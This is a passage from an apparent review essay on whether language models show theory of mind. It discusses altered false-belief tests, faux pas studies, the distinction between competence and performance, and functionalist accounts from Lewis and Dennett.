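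Shapira and colleagues wrote one new set among the six, applying all eight of Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's forty stories and adding versions of the mislabelled-container stories in which the label was correct. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects, but 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was on them rather than inside. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations. GPT-4 also did worse than the older model on questions about the other character (68.8% against 93.8%).

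Scores this far below chance again suggest a rule that works on the standard story, and further training may have strengthened that rule. But the rule cannot be as simple as naming the old location, because GPT-4 scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed their version of that story, so how it responds to such messages seems to depend on the wording or the form of the question. The two kinds on which GPT-4 scored 0% are also the two that people failed in Strachan and colleagues' study, though Shapira and colleagues did not test people on their own versions.

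In the stories about mislabelled containers, they report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than earlier models when the character could not read the label or had written it. They contradict themselves about transparent containers in these stories, listing them among both the improvements and the declines.

A story without transparent containers gives clearer evidence of a rule. Natalie and Michal are in the same room. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. Natalie never leaves, but ChatGPT answered that she would look in box A because she had not witnessed the move. Nothing in the story indicates that she missed it. The model seems to have added a detail from the usual version, in which Natalie leaves before Michal opens the box. This is only one example, and the story doesn't mention Natalie watching, though most readers would assume she was.

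Shapira and colleagues also looked for signs that models had memorised test questions. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one of the six sets, about everyday social situations, and found no significant difference between scores on its public questions and scores on questions its creators had never released. This is some evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but a model might still have learned the pattern that the questions share.

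Shapira and colleagues suggested several possible causes of the errors. People rarely write down the obvious, so models may learn to expect surprising continuations, such as a character being wrong about what is in a bottle. Models trained to be helpful may assume that every detail matters, including a label that the character can't read. Models may also tend to repeat whatever the text mentioned last, which could explain why they did well when the label was true. Each explanation is specific enough to test, for example by changing the order in which a story mentions the two objects. But Shapira and colleagues proposed them only after seeing the results and did not test them separately.

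They also stated the strict form of the robustness criterion, under which a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. This is hard to reconcile with their later concession that some failures come from lacking more basic skills. They note that a blind baby would presumably not know how transparent containers work either. A blind child who got the transparent story wrong for that reason could still understand that people have false beliefs.

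### How far word statistics go

If a shortcut depends on the wording of a story, researchers can balance the wording and see whether models still succeed. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, February 2026) did this with 41 openly available models. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. In the matching version, David is there when she moves it. Every passage mentions both places twice, and across the set the two places are equally often mentioned first and equally often mentioned last. A model that chose the place mentioned most often or most recently would therefore do no better than chance.

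There were twelve scenarios with sixteen versions each, or 192 passages. For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places as the next word:

log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

A positive value means the model favours the place where David left the wine. That answer is correct if he was away when the wine was moved and wrong if he was present. A model that tracks what David knows should therefore give higher values when he was away.

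Fourteen of the 41 models did so reliably. The best model answered 74.5% of the passages correctly, and the average was 56.4%. The 613 people who each read one passage were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy generally rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The study left out the leading commercial models, so it provides little evidence of what the best systems could do.

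These results are evidence against the idea that all success on false-belief stories comes from crude cues such as word order. But 74.5% is far from reliable, and most of the models showed no clear sensitivity to what the character knew.

Trott and colleagues also used the models to study people. If people answer such questions only from which words tend to follow which, a model's log odds should predict their answers, and whether the character saw the move should make no further difference. It did make a further difference, whichever model they used. Word statistics better explained a smaller effect, in which people chose the original place more often when the sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it said where David looks. The models showed the same effect, and its size in people was close to the middle of the models' range. A likely reason is that writers often use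 "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false.

In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (July 2026) quantified the main effect by reanalyzing the same human answers with log odds from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Features such as the order in which a passage mentioned the places explained about 3% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another. Adding GPT-3's log odds raised this to about 33%, and adding whether the character knew about the move raised it to about 66%. GPT-3's log odds also depend partly on what the character knows, so the first increase does not measure word statistics alone. The second increase is variation that GPT-3's predictions could not account for.

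A model's next-word probabilities come from text, but the model may produce them by tracking what each character has seen. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 33% as the part of human performance that involves no theory of mind. These studies examine how much someone could learn from language alone, but they don't establish what kind of process that learning produces.

### Where models stood in early 2026

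In tests de Haan and colleagues published in January 2026, the four reasoning models lost most of their marks on two stories about a flower, one with transparent containers and one that used the word "on". The wording of both stories may partly explain this.

In the "on" story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back into the room, and the next sentence is "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." The model must say where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The expected answer is the suitcase, since the flower is in plain view. But in Ullman's version John looks around the room, and de Haan and colleagues left that out, so a reader has to assume that Adu has already noticed the flower.

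The transparent version has the same problem. Adu leaves the flower in a clear plastic bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium, but the story doesn't say that the aquarium is transparent or that Adu looks at it. The story that replaced this one, about a see-through shoebox, says that "you can see what is inside", and the models mostly got it right. As with the human errors, the remark about not knowing what happened can't be the whole explanation, since it also appears in the story in which Lin telephones Adu. But that story also says that Adu believes what Lin tells him.

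Claude's reasoning on the "on" story resembles ChatGPT's answer about Natalie. Claude wrote that Adu did not know about the move, called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues accept that this could look like a pattern learned in training, but they prefer their explanation about picturing the scene. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what produced its answer.

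Some of their other items also have problems. In one, they replaced the label that Sam can't read with a road sign that Jake can't read, and asked which way he would turn his car. The story gives no reason for him to turn either way. GPT-5 scored zero on this question, although the paper says that models were completely wrong only on the two flower stories. The scoring also gave credit for an answer corrected after a follow-up question. With its reasoning switched off, Claude said that Jake, who had put toys in a shoebox and labelled it himself, believed it contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it replied that they were right to question this, changed its answer and received half marks. The question may have worked as a hint that the first answer was wrong, much as the movement of von Osten's head signalled Hans to stop.

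Nickel and colleagues reported steeper drops in February 2026, but their six open models were older, from 2023 and 2024. The models struggled with transparent containers and the preposition "on", and also with several changes unrelated to space. When they answered directly, they averaged 67.2% on the unaltered stories, but only 35.4% if the character could not read the label and 36.1% if the information came from someone known to lie. They averaged 37.6% when they had to infer a belief from people's tastes, as in a story about a gift from parents who know that their daughter likes only chocolate truffles.

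Asking for written-out reasoning raised the average on six of the ten kinds of alteration and lowered it on four. The largest gain, from 36.1% to 61.1%, was for stories with an untrustworthy informant. The average fell from 55.7% to 43.6% for stories in which something changes by itself, such as green mangoes that ripen, and from 37.6% to 25.5% for stories about tastes. It also fell for stories with labels the character can't read and stories with objects placed on containers. Nickel and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning can drop a detail that appears early in the story and matters only at the end. With so few questions of each kind, some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

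Nickel and colleagues also compared the belief that a model wrote down after each sentence with a set of correct answers. Models whose steps were right were more likely to give the right final answer, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.58. The researchers conclude that the models mostly fail because they make a mistake along the way, not because they ignore their own reasoning. That may be true, but easy stories would also tend to produce both correct steps and correct answers.

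All of these results concern models released before 2026, so they don't show whether the current leading systems still make the same errors.

### A memorised script or a poor grasp of the scene

The two main explanations for the errors are that a model has memorised a script, such as "the character looks where he left the object" or "the character believes the label", or that it reasons about beliefs but fails to work out what a character can see. Both predict errors with transparent containers and objects in plain view, so the most famous alterations do little to separate them, and the other kinds are more useful for this.

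| Alteration | Script predicts | Poor grasp of the scene predicts | Six open models, answering directly | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent container | Error | Error | 38.9% | Mostly passed the shoebox, mostly failed the flower story |
| Object on the container | Error | Error | 32.9% | Failed |
| Character cannot read | Error | No error | 35.4% | Mostly passed |
| Character filled or labelled the container | Error | No error | 45.9% | Mostly passed |
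| Question about another character | Error | No error | 71.5% | Not tested |
| Unrelated details | No error | No error | 66.7% | Not tested |

A script explains the older models' errors better than trouble picturing the scene does. Someone who can't picture a room should still understand that a person who can't read learns nothing from a label. GPT-3.5 also gave the standard answer when the story said that Sam believed her friend, although understanding this doesn't require picturing the scene. The script explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the six open models did well when the question was about another character. The errors about tastes and ripening fruit suggest that they also had trouble with other kinds of inference.

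Another test uses stories in which the character is right, because a model that follows the script will still treat the character as mistaken. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from 2025 on a reworded set of stories about moved objects. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at its highest setting, answered 97% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 49% of the true-belief ones. A smaller model, o3-mini, scored 62.5% on false beliefs and 65.5% on true ones when it reasoned briefly, and 99.5% and 28.5% when it reasoned at length. Its average was 64% both times, so the extra reasoning made it more inclined to say that characters were mistaken but no better at telling when they were. If the test had included only false-belief stories, o3-mini would have seemed excellent at inferring beliefs when it reasoned at length. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, did better on true beliefs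 (80.5%) than on false ones (38.5%).

The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested abandoned the script when the story said that Adu believed Lin's message or that the contents of the shoebox were visible, but kept to it when they had to infer that Adu would see the flower. This suggests that the script and the poor grasp of the scene jointly cause the errors, with the model treating a character who was away as mistaken unless the text clearly says otherwise. Two other results fit this account. GPT-4 improved in Pi and colleagues' experiment when the story said that the character recognised what was in the container, and ChatGPT made its mistake about Natalie in a story that never said she saw the ring move.

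This account can be falsified, unlike a general complaint about shallow patterns. It predicts that the reasoning models will answer correctly if the "on" story says that Adu sees the flower as he comes in, but will keep making errors if it says only that he was in the room when Lin moved it. People would need to be tested on the same versions, because they may make the same assumption about a character who has been away.

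## Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, a system's underlying capacity, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Performance also depends on memory, attention, wording and other factors, so someone who reasons well about other minds can still misread a story about a transparent bag. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction for language in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that comparisons between people and machines need it too. If it applies to language models, an error on an altered story might show only that the model had trouble with some part of the story other than the reasoning about minds.

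### Knowing and doing

English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" usually know the right form. English speakers also stumble over sentences like "The letter that the clerk that the manager hired lost has turned up", because the sentence overloads their memory even though each clause follows familiar rules. Most of them could work out who lost what with pencil and paper, but that would not help them understand a Mandarin sentence if they knew no Mandarin.

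Researchers can change the test to find out which kind of failure it has revealed. Firestone gives the example of infants' grasp of gravity. Babies drop their toys without seeming to care what will happen, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed infants objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They seemed to know more about gravity than their behaviour with toys had suggested.

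Changing the test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. This made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, not just the means to speak.

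Firestone wants comparisons to be "species-fair", meaning that a creature's practical limits should not decide the result. One way to do this is to give people the machine's limits. Some image classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle. The answer looks less absurd given that the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance.

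Strachan and colleagues tested people on Ullman's altered stories in writing, which also put them in the machine's position, since they couldn't look at the room. Their errors would have surprised anyone who assumed that people find the stories easy. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of assumption "anthropofabulation", which means judging a machine against an inflated view of human competence.

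### What a story demands besides theory of mind

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied the distinction to language models, citing Firestone and Andrew Lampinen on fair comparisons. Hu and Frank separate a test's auxiliary demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand, because the test-taker must also understand the story. A test with fewer auxiliary demands is purer, though not necessarily easier.

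By this standard, 213 × 261 is just a harder test of multiplication than 5 × 5, whereas the transparent bag requires an extra inference about what Sam can see. It is harder to settle whether that inference is an auxiliary demand or part of theory of mind.

Hu and Frank tested thirteen open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used four kinds of task, none of them about theory of mind, and measured each ability in two ways. To test grammar, for example, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. Asking is more demanding because the model also has to interpret the question. Models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. The link with size was statistically reliable for three of the four tasks, though one family of models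 mostly didn't show it. For two of the tasks, Hu and Frank also followed a single model through its training, and the gap shrank as training progressed.

These results suggest that a small model's failure is weaker evidence about its competence than a large model's failure on the same test. They also suggest that if newer models do better on false-belief stories, part of the improvement may come from handling the format better.

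The task demands that Hu and Frank studied cannot explain GPT-3.5's errors on Ullman's stories. Ullman measured next-word probabilities, so GPT-3.5 did not have to interpret a question about its own predictions or compose an answer. Anyone who attributes the errors to performance has to identify a different task demand that caused them.

Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, suggest several reasons, besides a lack of theory of mind, why a model might fail on an altered story. The story may involve physical reasoning, more characters, unfamiliar words or more text to keep track of. They write that if a model failed because it didn't know what "transparent" meant, one should hesitate before concluding that it lacks theory of mind.

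Hu and colleagues also describe a problem with turning an acted scene into text. Psychologists originally used dolls or puppets, and a child watching them can decide what to look at, whereas readers look for a reason behind every detail. Their example is a version of the transparent bag story with the added detail that Sam can neither smell nor taste what is inside. This would be too obvious to notice in an acted scene, but in writing it might suggest that Sam has only the label to rely on.

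Their other example comes from Shapira and colleagues' test set. A hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says that it contains video. A computer engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The expected answer is that she thinks the drive contains audio, but the word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused. Hu and colleagues think that people who know they are being tested may be better than models at disregarding such hints.

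The word "yet" also introduces the label in Kosinski's original popcorn story, where the label gives the right answer. A model that gives too much weight to such hints would tend to pass the standard story and fail the altered one. If this explains the failures, then passing the standard story is also doubtful evidence of theory of mind. Hu and colleagues offer this explanation without an experiment to test it, such as comparing each story with a version that mentions the label in neutral words.

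### Children who fail and adults who forget

Developmental psychologists have argued about the same question for decades. Most three-year-olds fail the standard false-belief task and most four-year-olds pass it. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes the dispute between researchers who think children acquire the concept of belief at about four and those who think younger children already have it but lack the attention and self-control the task requires.

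In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) argued that the task requires abilities besides theory of mind and tests only part of theory of mind.

A child who hears the story of Sally's chocolate has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the chocolate being moved, and remember both hiding places. The child also has to understand that the question is about where Sally will look, not where she ought to look. When researchers made the question clearer, made the new location less salient or gave children a memory aid, three-year-olds often passed. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that this showed at best a "fragile and fragmentary" understanding. Bloom and German conceded that such modifications lower the age of success by only about six months to a year. Someone who holds that a conceptual change happens at four could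 accept this by saying that it happens slightly earlier.

Children of two and a half have since scored above chance on a simplified false-belief task after two trials practising the kind of answer it requires. They failed when the experimenters made the practice less effective, or when they also had to suppress a strong pull towards the object's real location. One would expect this pattern if the demands of answering had been hiding some understanding of false belief.

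Bloom and German's stronger evidence came from tasks that make similar demands but involve no beliefs. In one, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. In another, the experimenter puts a marble in a box and hides the box behind a screen, then puts a second marble in a replica box in front of the screen and moves it to a replica basket. The child has to say where the marble behind the screen is. Three-year-olds fail both tasks, so their failure on the false-belief task may have nothing to do with belief. In the studies that Bloom and German cite, older autistic children passed both tasks but failed the false-belief one, which suggests a more specific difficulty.

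A similar control would help with language models. Researchers could ask the model what food is visible in a photograph of the transparent bag taken from the side with the misleading label. If the model answers "popcorn" for the photograph but "chocolate" for Sam's belief, it understands transparency well enough, but if it gets both wrong, it may not.

To show that theory of mind goes beyond false belief, Bloom and German described an experiment with two-year-olds. Each child watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. When they later asked the parent for help, the children named the toy and pointed to its place more often if the parent had been absent. They seemed to take account of what the parent knew, although children of that age fail the standard test. Bloom and German also noted that younger children can recognise goals and imitate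 what someone was trying to do. These abilities concern intention and don't require the child to understand that anyone is mistaken.

For a toddler or a chimpanzee, it is reasonable to conclude that passing the false-belief task is informative but failing it may not be. This conclusion doesn't hold for a language model, which may pass by using a shortcut.

Older children also have trouble with stories in which nobody is mistaken. In *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) looked for the cause of their errors on these true-belief stories, which usually serve as controls, in how children interpret the test. A child may wonder, for instance, why an adult is asking something so obvious. Other psychologists think the errors reveal a halfway stage in understanding belief, which happens to produce the right answers on false-belief tasks. The transparent bag is also a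 true-belief story, since Sam can see the popcorn, and OpenAI's o1 likewise did far better on false beliefs than on true ones. Given the dispute about children, we can't tell from this pattern alone whether the problem lies in competence or in performance.

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) argued in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* that even adults do not reliably use their theory of mind to interpret what others do. In their game, a "director" tells the participant how to move objects around a grid. Some compartments are open only on the participant's side, so the director can't see what is in them. Suppose both players can see a cassette tape, but only the participant can see a roll of sticky tape. If the director says to move the tape, he must mean the cassette. But participants tried to move the hidden object in 30% of cases, and 71% of them did so at least once in four opportunities.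 Nobody tried to move the hidden object when it didn't fit the director's description.

Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, suspected that the script caused some of the errors. A real speaker who knows that some objects are hidden would probably say "the cassette", so a listener who expects this has some reason to think that "the tape" means the sticky tape. In their online version of the game, the error rate was 43% with the original script and 24% when directors chose their own words. Most of the remaining errors involved two pairs of objects that were hard to tell apart in words, such as a round hairbrush and a flat one. Without those pairs, the rate was 10%.

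So part of the apparent failure came from reasonable expectations about how people speak. But some errors remained, even though every participant in the online game had passed a quiz showing that they knew which objects the director couldn't see. In another experiment with this kind of game, adults made more errors when they had to go by the speaker's perspective than when they had to follow an arbitrary rule, which suggests that using another person's knowledge is difficult in itself. People who have a theory of mind evidently don't always use it, even when they have just shown that they know the relevant fact.

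### Supplying one missing inference at a time

Pi and colleagues looked for the source of the transparent-container errors with a method they called SCALPEL, which adds the steps that a reader would normally infer. In one of their fourteen stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to complete the sentence "She loves eating" with "ice cream" or "jam". The question is about what Anna likes, and answering it requires working out what she thinks she has found.

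Each model gave 280 answers per version. The researchers swapped the contents and the label so that a model couldn't succeed by associating a food with a type of container. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Version of the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
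| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | Not tested | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Adding that Anna looks at the container doubled GPT-4's score but left it below chance. Adding that she recognises the contents raised the score much more. This larger gain appeared in nearly all fourteen scenarios, so it was not due to a lucky change of wording in one or two.

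Pi and colleagues added the last two versions afterwards as controls, without preregistering them. The longer story puts more text between the label and the question, which might make the label less influential. If that were the whole explanation, recognising the label should have helped as much as recognising the contents, but it raised the score only to 27%. The new sentence also mentions Anna's mental state, which might have prompted the model to consider her point of view. The version in which she visualises the contents also mentions her mental state, and it raised the score to 56%. The researchers could run these two controls only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had used.

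GPT-4 scored about 69 percentage points higher on the story in which Anna recognises the contents than on the unchanged story. About half of that gain also appeared when she only visualised them, so that half doesn't depend on her knowing what they are. The other half seems to depend on the recognition itself.

The controls do not rule out that GPT-4 may have learned to answer with the contents whenever someone "recognises what is inside", without tracking who did the recognising. To test this, one could make the container opaque and have Anna's brother look inside and recognise the ice cream while Anna reads only the label. A model that relies on the phrase would answer "ice cream", and one that tracks Anna's knowledge would answer "jam".

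Pi and colleagues thought their results supported the idea that altered stories impose auxiliary demands, which can hide a model's abilities. But they also wrote that the inferences they had supplied are arguably crucial parts of theory of mind. Someone with a robust theory of mind should realise without help that a person looking at ice cream through clear plastic will know it is ice cream.

The second conclusion is more convincing. Theory of mind includes understanding that people normally come to know about what they see, but a mindreader could be unaware that light passes through clear plastic. Spelling out the physical fact had no effect, while spelling out what Anna did and knew had large effects. GPT-4's difficulty was therefore mostly with the part of the task that belongs to theory of mind.

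Treating this inference as an auxiliary demand would also discount the evidence from the toddlers. The two-year-olds who pointed to the toy on the shelf showed some understanding of other minds by responding to what a parent had seen. If linking seeing to knowing is evidence of theory of mind in a child, failing to make that link has to count against a language model.

When GPT-4 was told that Anna recognised the ice cream, it usually inferred that she was delighted because she loved ice cream. It could apparently infer a character's desires from her knowledge more reliably than it could infer what she knew, a difference that a simple failure rate would hide. GPT-3.5 did little better than guess even with that help. Both models date from 2023, and these results may not apply to newer ones.

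### Caution and bias in the faux pas test

In SCALPEL, the missing step was part of the ability under test. Strachan and colleagues found a clearer performance error in stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and people normally answer that she didn't.

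GPT-4 did worse than people on this test, and GPT-3.5 did worse still. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, had otherwise been the weakest of the three, but here it outperformed people. It scored 100% in all but one of its fifteen runs, so judged by scores alone, it understood faux pas best.

The GPT models' errors were unusual. They recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked what Lisa knew, they usually answered that the story didn't provide enough information. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know. Taken literally, the models' usual answer is defensible, since the story doesn't rule out that Lisa had heard about the curtains.

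Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might think of both possibilities but not judge either more likely. Or they might judge ignorance more likely but be too cautious to commit to it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked the models whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

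This result alone could be misleading, because the right answer was always that the speaker didn't know. A model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories in three versions each. The speaker's remark suggested ignorance in one version, suggested knowledge in another and was neutral in the third. They tested 900 people and collected 90 answers per version from each model.

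Compared with the neutral version, GPT-4 chose ignorance more often when the remark suggested ignorance, and knowledge more often when the remark suggested knowledge. It was still more cautious than people, saying it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers to the neutral version, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

LLaMA2 judged the speaker to be ignorant more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, so the story had some effect on its answers. But it showed no significant difference between the neutral remark and the one that implied the speaker knew. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, whereas people did so for only 19% of the neutral versions and 30% of those that implied knowledge. Its excellent score on the original test seems to have come largely from a bias toward the answers that the test counted as correct.

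The model with the lower score had therefore made better use of the information about the speaker. Strachan and colleagues describe this as a gap between competence and performance, and suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making unsupported statements may have caused the caution. They did not test this. GPT-4's low scores on tactless remarks in Shapira and colleagues' study may partly reflect the same caution.

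The experiment rules out the simplest interpretation of GPT-4's low score, that it could not infer what the speaker knew. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 understood faux pas as people do. People usually settle on the most likely explanation without being asked to, while GPT-4 needed a question that prompted it to compare the alternatives.

### When an appeal to performance can be wrong

A sceptic may object that the distinction between competence and performance can excuse any failure, because a model's defenders can always blame the wording, the length or some unfamiliar object. Each excuse moves the likelihood ratio of a failure towards 1. If defenders can make one every time without further evidence, failures on altered stories provide no evidence about the model's competence.

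The objection is fair when nobody tests the excuse. But Nim's case shows that an appeal to performance can fail, and Firestone gives an example from machines. Image-recognition networks of the time could not reliably judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The pictures were clear, the networks had only two possible answers, and it was hard to see how human eyesight could give people an advantage. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. With the obvious excuses ruled out, Firestone took the failure to reflect a real difference in what the networks could do.

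Blaming a failure on performance is testable if the explanation names a specific demand that can be removed while the task still requires the capacity being tested. If the system succeeds once the demand is removed, the explanation gains support; if it still fails, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. For example, "the model gives no definite answer without proof" predicts that the model will do better when asked what is likely, whereas "the story is confusing" doesn't predict anything.

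Controls also have to show that the change didn't give the answer away. Adding "Sam believes that the bag contains popcorn" to the transparent story would probably produce nearly perfect scores, but these would show only that the model can repeat a sentence. The knowledge-implied stories in the faux pas study were a suitable control, because a model that merely took the new question as a cue to answer "didn't know" would have got them wrong. SCALPEL's controls are only partly adequate, since they can't show whether GPT-4 kept track of who recognised the contents. The hints that Hu and colleagues found in the written stories could be tested by rewriting the stories without them, but until someone does that, they remain only possible explanations for the models' errors.

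By this standard, GPT-3.5's most damaging error is the one about the trusted friend. It made that error even though the story already included a statement that Sam believes her friend, the kind of step that helped GPT-4 so much in SCALPEL. GPT-4's errors with transparent containers are easier to explain as the failure of one particular inference, though that inference is part of theory of mind.

Deciding what counts as competence in a network is also difficult. Psychologists can measure a person's memory and attention separately, so they have independent grounds for blaming a failure on either one. Hu and Frank admit that their idea of a demand on a language model is informal, and that it is unclear how such demands arise in the model's computation. For now, claiming that a model has a hidden competence mostly means predicting that it will succeed across many different stories once certain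 obstacles are removed. Success on one reworded story only weakly supports such a broad prediction.

How much hidden competence matters also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Hu and colleagues accept that a product that could cause emotional or physical harm may need to work under the most adverse conditions, whatever the reason for its errors. People seldom mention everything they have seen or noticed, so a chatbot that can reason about beliefs only when told these details will often misjudge what its users know.

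## Functionalism and imperfect competence

Whether a system can get altered stories wrong and still have a theory of mind depends partly on what mental states are. According to functionalism, a widely held view in the philosophy of mind, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically causes and that makes people wince, worry and look for relief. Neurons or silicon could play the role, so functionalism doesn't in principle rule out a machine with a mind. But real states seldom play their roles perfectly, so a functionalist has to say how badly a state can play its role and still count as that mental state.

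### Filling a role nearly well enough

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), David Lewis took the roles from common sense. Everyone knows many truisms about how mental states relate to perception, behaviour and one another, and a mental state is whatever stands in those relations. He compared this to a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z committed a murder, and describes what each of them did. The guests have never heard these names, but they can understand from the story that "X" means whoever did the things attributed to X.

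If the detective is wrong about when Y went up to the attic, then nobody did everything the story says Y did. Lewis held that "Y" still names the person who comes closest, if that person comes close enough and nobody else comes equally close. He called this a near-realisation of the story. In the same way, a state can be a belief even if a few of the truisms about belief are false of it. Lewis did not say how to measure closeness.

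Theory of mind is a capacity rather than a single state, but it too has a role. It takes in what a character has seen, read, heard and wanted, and produces predictions of what she will think, say and do. A system that gets most of these connections right nearly fills the role. Some connections matter more than others, though. A system that doesn't know clear plastic is see-through lacks a fact about plastic. But if what Sam sees makes no difference to what the system takes her to believe, it is hard to call the state it attributes to her a belief.

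GPT-3.5 was in the second position in 2023, because it said that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate in all of Ullman's altered versions. It also fails Lewis's condition about rivals, because a state that merely records the label's text would fit its answers at least as well. GPT-4 came closer, but in Pi and colleagues' experiment it was weak at inferring that someone who looks at a thing recognises it.

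### Patterns with exceptions

Daniel Dennett's version of the idea puts less weight on what is inside the system. In what he calls the intentional stance, one treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick flies at his head, although nobody could trace the light from the brick through his eyes and nerves to his muscles. For Dennett, beliefs are real as long as we can predict behaviour this well by attributing them.

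The predictions sometimes fail, and *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses printed dots to explain why that need not matter. Each of its six frames starts with 900 dots, in rows of ten black, ten white, ten black and so on, which form five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. One frame is almost perfect, two have 25% noise but still visibly show the bars, and one has so much noise that nobody could find a pattern in it. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the frame is shorter than a list of all 900 dots. "Bars, with the following exceptions" is shorter if there are few exceptions.

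Information theory makes this exact. If a fraction p of the dots has flipped colour, the best code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(p) bits on average, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With 1% of the dots flipped, this is about 73 bits. With 25% flipped it is about 730, which still saves something, and with 50% it is 900, which saves nothing. If every dot is flipped, H(p) falls back to zero, because the frame has a perfect pattern again, with black and white swapped.

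A language model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong at random is a noisy version of a system that tracks beliefs. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, GPT-4 got every story with a transparent container wrong. Errors that consistent aren't noise, so its answers to those stories follow some pattern other than tracking beliefs.

Dennett describes two observers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for its errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated and makes fewer errors, but both can get rich. One could bet in the same way on GPT-4's answers to the altered stories about moved objects. The table shows how often three descriptions would have predicted those answers, assuming each wrong answer named the other place.

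| Kind of story | It tracks the character's belief | It names the old place | It treats a character who was away as mistaken, unless someone told him of the move or he made it himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character | 83.3% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Question about the mover | 68.8% | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| Transparent containers | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Object on the container | 0% | 100% | 100% |
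| Average | 50% | 69% | 90% |

On this mixture of stories, assuming that GPT-4 tracked beliefs would have predicted its answers no better than a coin toss. The third description does much better and is only a little more complicated than the second. But it was based on these results, so it would have to be tested on new stories. A different mixture would also change all three averages.

Dennett would not conclude from one failed prediction that an interpretation is wrong. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella differently, but both usually predict her behavior well. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones may treat his error as noise, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster. This conflicts with Ullman's view that a few outlying failures should outweigh average performance.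 Dennett does allow that an interpretation can be plainly wrong. One sign is that its defenders need ever stranger excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

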